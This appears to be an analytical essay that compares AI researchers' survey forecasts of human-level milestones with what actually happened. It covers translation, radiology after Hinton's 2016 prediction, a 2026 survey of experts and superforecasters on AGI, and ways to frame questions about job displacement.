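The most widely cited dates for when machines will match or beat people come from three surveys of AI researchers, which Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The surveys included milestones in translation, telephone service, music and Go, so we can compare the dates with what happened to people in those fields.

### The milestones and their dates

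In the 2016 survey, 352 researchers responded, about a fifth of those invited. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) combined their answers in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* to estimate the year by which each milestone had a 50% chance of becoming feasible. In the 2023 survey, "feasible" meant that one of the best-funded laboratories could reach the milestone within a year if it chose to, and respondents had to ignore whether any laboratory would.

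In the table, each date for the 2016 survey is 2016 plus the median waiting time. The 2022 dates come from Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*. Alexander's dates for the 2016 survey are one to nine years earlier than the paper's, probably because he combined the answers differently, so the two columns are not strictly comparable.

| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
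| Translate as well as "a human who is fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation", across most kinds of text and widely spoken languages | 2024 | 2027 | Met for general text by 2024 or 2025 at the latest |
| Serve phone banking customers "as well as human operators can, without annoying customers more than humans" | 2024 | 2027 | Unclear, as AI agents still trailed experts at one large company in 2026 |
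| Produce the audio of a song "good enough to reach the US Top 40" | 2027 | 2029 | Unclear, though AI beat independent musicians on short clips by 2024 |
| Imitate a pop star so well that "experienced listeners can't distinguish" the result from a new song | 2027 | 2027 | Unclear, as blind tests used lesser-known musicians |
| Beat top professionals at Go after "training only on as many games as the best Go players have played" | 2034 | 2032 | Unmet in 2023 |

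Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that, in 2023, the researchers they surveyed gave all five milestones at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years.

The translation forecast was close, but it was a poor guide to what would happen to translators' work. Within about a year of the 2016 survey, freelancers began losing jobs because of Google's switch to neural translation. The researchers surveyed had expected it to take eight years for a machine to match an untrained bilingual. Grace and colleagues also summarised this milestone as AI outperforming humans at translating languages, which sounds like a much higher standard than matching an amateur.

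The Go milestone has even less to do with employment. AlphaGo had already beaten Lee Sedol when the survey opened in May 2016, so the question was about how efficiently a machine learns. AlphaGo had probably played about a hundred million games against itself, while Lee had played perhaps 50,000 in his life. Sponsors and spectators have no reason to care how many games a machine needs, and professionals kept earning prize money after machines surpassed them by training on far more games.

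### How accurate the researchers were

Alexander checked all 32 milestones in the 2016 survey against events up to 2023. The median dates were too early for six and too late for six, which seems impressive. The 2022 survey did much worse. Nine milestones had been met by 2023, all earlier than the median researcher had expected in 2022. Some had been met before the survey began. For example, an AI had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the researchers predicted this for 2027.

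Alexander suspects that people choose a waiting time that sounds reasonable for the task's difficulty, whatever year it is. In the six years between the two surveys, the predicted date for the typical milestone moved back three years. A forecast made this way can be right by luck if the survey happens at the right time.

*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, a blog post for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, gave the 2016 forecasts a Brier score of 0.21. This score is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Randomly shuffling the forecast dates among the milestones gave 0.31, so the researchers had some idea of which abilities would come first, but their forecasts scored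 only slightly better than always saying 50%.

### Every task in 2047, every job in 2116

The surveys also asked one group of respondents when machines would be able to do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers", and asked another group when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation.

| Survey | Even chance for every task | Even chance for every occupation | Gap |
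|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines should become able to do every occupation at about the same time as they become able to do every task. Respondents were randomly assigned to the questions, so the two groups should have held similar views.

In 2022 and 2023, the instructions for both questions were to think about "feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. This is sensible for measuring capability, but anyone who reads the answers as dates for job losses assumes the parity view without arguing for it. The definition excludes a machine that is slightly worse than a person but costs a hundredth as much, and the dates don't account for buyers who prefer a person.

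One explanation for the gap is how the questions were framed. Even within the question about tasks, small changes in wording changed the answers a lot. In 2023, respondents asked for the year with a 50% chance put it 17 years away, while the answers of those asked for the chance in particular years implied 34 years. The occupation question also came after questions about truck drivers, shop assistants, surgeons and AI researchers, and about the last job that machines would be able to do. Respondents who had just thought about surgery may have pictured harder work than those who had just thought about folding laundry.

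Another explanation is that researchers read the words differently. *High-Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor*, an essay by a former employee of AI Impacts, suggests that "task" may sound narrow and well specified, while an occupation includes vague responsibilities. Some people may also have counted physical work when thinking about occupations but not when thinking about tasks. The essay finds none of the explanations fully satisfactory but favours this one.

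The third explanation is a real lag in adoption. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in an earlier version of the 2023 survey's results, say that despite the instructions, some respondents may have predicted when machines would take over occupations. If that explained the whole gap, respondents would expect firms to pay people for about 70 years to do work that machines do better and more cheaply. This can happen where customers want to watch people compete, as in chess, but it is hard to believe that it would happen in bookkeeping.

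Framing and differences in interpretation probably explain most of the gap. The occupation date is also unstable. It became 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier the following year. Many respondents gave probabilities only for the next 50 years, so a date such as 2116 depends on the curve that the analysts fitted to their answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that fitting and combining those curves requires several judgments. By one method, the two questions together give 2073. Asking the same people both questions, then a separate one about adoption, would show how much of the gap is a delay that they actually expect.

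A 2019 survey used a different threshold, asking when machines would beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) cautions that such changes make much of its data hard to compare with the other surveys. Individual answers also varied widely. In one set of results in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), the paper on the 2019 survey, nine researchers estimated when there would be an even chance of human-level translation, and their answers ranged from one year to 200 years ahead.

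### Radiology

The best-known parity forecast about a single job came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images. According to *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than people within five years, or ten at most.

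Radiology looked easy to automate. The writer Deena Mousa, quoted in Inside Story, calls it "a field optimised for human replacement". Scans are digital, reading them is largely pattern recognition, and a later diagnosis often shows whether the reading was right.

The ten years in Hinton's prediction ended in 2026, and radiologists are in short supply. Their average salary was $571,000 in 2025. US hospitals offered a record 1,208 training positions that year, 4% more than in 2024, according to Gans, an economist who heard Hinton's talk. Synthesis Health's *AI Helps Radiology* (2026) reports that they offered 1,241 in 2026 and filled 97.6% of them, down from 98.4% in 2025. About 20 more trainees therefore started than the year before, even though students' interest had dipped slightly. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects radiology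 employment to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

Hinton was partly right about the technology. *Stop training radiologists*, a blog post named after his advice, reports that AI already reads eye scans better than people, although the eye-care workforce is still growing. A tool at the Mayo Clinic saves one radiologist 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025). But each of these examples covers one kind of image, while a radiologist has to notice anything wrong in any kind. Gans argues that AI needs more well-labelled images than exist for many conditions, so people still have to decide what to look for and which model to use. General-purpose models may weaken that argument because they do not need separate training for every question.

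Saving time on one image has not made whole departments much faster. Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026) describes the gains as far more complicated than promised. Andrew Moriarity, a radiologist it interviewed, compares today's tools to early self-driving cars, which needed twice as many people as an ordinary car.

One reason radiologists have kept their jobs is that they do more than read scans. They also advise other doctors on which scan to order and what the result means for a patient, and some carry out procedures such as biopsies. AI that reads images well therefore takes over only part of the job.

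Errors are also expensive. Suppose that AI would save a hospital $40 on each scan and that a missed cancer costs it $500,000 in compensation and further treatment. By the buyer's comparison, the hospital should accept at most eight extra missed cancers per 100,000 scans ($40 ÷ $500,000). When errors cost this much, AI has to be almost as accurate as the radiologist before it is worth using alone, which is close to the parity view. A regulator may also require approval for each use, and a hospital may want a doctor to take legal responsibility for the report even if the software is more accurate.

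Finally, demand for scans has grown as the population has aged and cancer rates have risen. If AI cut the time per scan by 20% and the number of scans rose by 25%, radiologists would work the same number of hours as before. Without AI, the extra scans would have required more hours, so AI would have displaced some of their work without any jobs disappearing. Rising pay and full training programmes therefore show that Hinton's forecast about jobs failed, but they do not show that AI has had no effect on demand for radiologists.

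The forecast would have done harm if hospitals had followed it. Training a radiologist takes about five years after medical school, so stopping training in 2016 would have reduced the supply of new specialists from about 2021, in the middle of a shortage. Radiologists may still lose work if AI learns to read every kind of scan without supervision and regulators allow it, but anyone forecasting that loss also has to predict the regulators' decision and the number of scans.

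### A milestone set at the top tenth of professionals

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) about artificial general intelligence. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines this as a system that is on sale and outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system could cost up to five times as much to run as the human labour it matched.

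The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047. Combining the experts' two answers gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050, and the chance would reach 50% only in the late 2050s.

The panel's milestone is late for office work as a whole because it depends on the hardest occupation. AI could surpass average workers in most occupations, and the best in many, years before it surpassed the top tenth of judges or scientists. Employers can also hire fewer people before AI beats the top tenth. Translators lost orders to software much worse than the average professional.

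Reaching the milestone would not guarantee job losses either. If a person costs $60 an hour, the AI could cost up to $300 for the same work and still meet the milestone. Few firms would pay that for routine work unless better output or faster delivery was worth the extra $240. Buyers may also want a human for some services, and the law may require one. A median date of 2050 is therefore compatible both with heavy displacement in the early 2030s and with many occupations surviving after 2050.

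The date may be too late even as a forecast of capability. In an earlier survey, the median expert on this panel expected the best AI to score 33% on a hard programming test by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score on one set of the test's problems soon after the survey closed. The 2026 survey also asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed three weeks later, the research organisation METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

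### Forecasting displacement directly

Epoch AI's *Challenges in predicting AI automation* criticises most existing methods because they score whether AI could in principle do a task but leave out costs, incentives and the reorganisation of work. Many also don't distinguish full automation from partial automation, such as the post-editing that cut translators' pay.

Forecasters can be right about AI capability and still be wrong about what buyers will do. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, collected predictions for 2025. Its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast was about right on benchmark scores but underestimated the growth of AI companies' revenue.

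Some newer milestones are closer to the choices buyers make. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A buyer might compare the two options this way, but the company never has to choose and may keep both. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog proposed tracking spending on AI as a share of payroll instead, because labour laws make layoffs a poor measure. Spending is easy to observe, but it includes spending on new uses of AI, and it can fall when AI gets cheaper even if AI is doing more of the work.

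A question about displacement needs an outcome for the people in the role, a comparison group to stand in for the world without AI, and fixed dates. For translators it might read:

> Between 2025 and 2030, will the total inflation-adjusted pay of US translators, including freelancers, fall by at least 20% relative to total pay in a named group of comparison occupations?

Total pay is a better measure than the number of jobs because translators' rates fell before their numbers did. If by 2030 there are 10% fewer translators and each earns 15% less, their total pay will have fallen by 23.5%. If total pay in the comparison occupations has risen by 5%, translators are 27% behind, and the answer to the question is yes. Counting only jobs would show just the 10% fall. This total cannot be calculated from the official US figures, so whoever writes the question would need tax records or a survey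 that follows the same translators each year.

The comparison occupations should have similar pay and education but little exposure to AI. The question should list them before anyone sees the results, and its author can check that pay in the two groups followed similar trends in earlier years.

For other roles the measure has to change.

| Role | Measure | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Paid hours per customer, including suppliers' staff abroad | Similar companies that have not yet automated |
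| Radiology | Radiologists' hours per scan and in total | Hospitals that adopt the same AI later |
| Companionship | Time spent with friends and relatives | Similar people whom researchers randomly assign to go without AI |

A forecast also needs a threshold for the size of the change, which Gartner's rehiring forecast lacks. It is better to ask for the probability of a 10%, 25% and 50% shortfall in each of several years. The researchers' answers shifted by decades depending on how the question was asked, so half the forecasters should give probabilities for fixed years and the other half years for fixed probabilities.

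Forecasters could also answer each question twice, assuming first that AI reaches human parity on a named test by 2028 and then that it does not. Someone who holds the parity view should give a probability close to zero in the second case. Someone who holds the cost-and-availability view might give 50% in the first and 35% in the second. Only one assumption will come true for any role, so a single result would be weak evidence about which view is right, and forecasters would need to answer both questions for dozens of roles.
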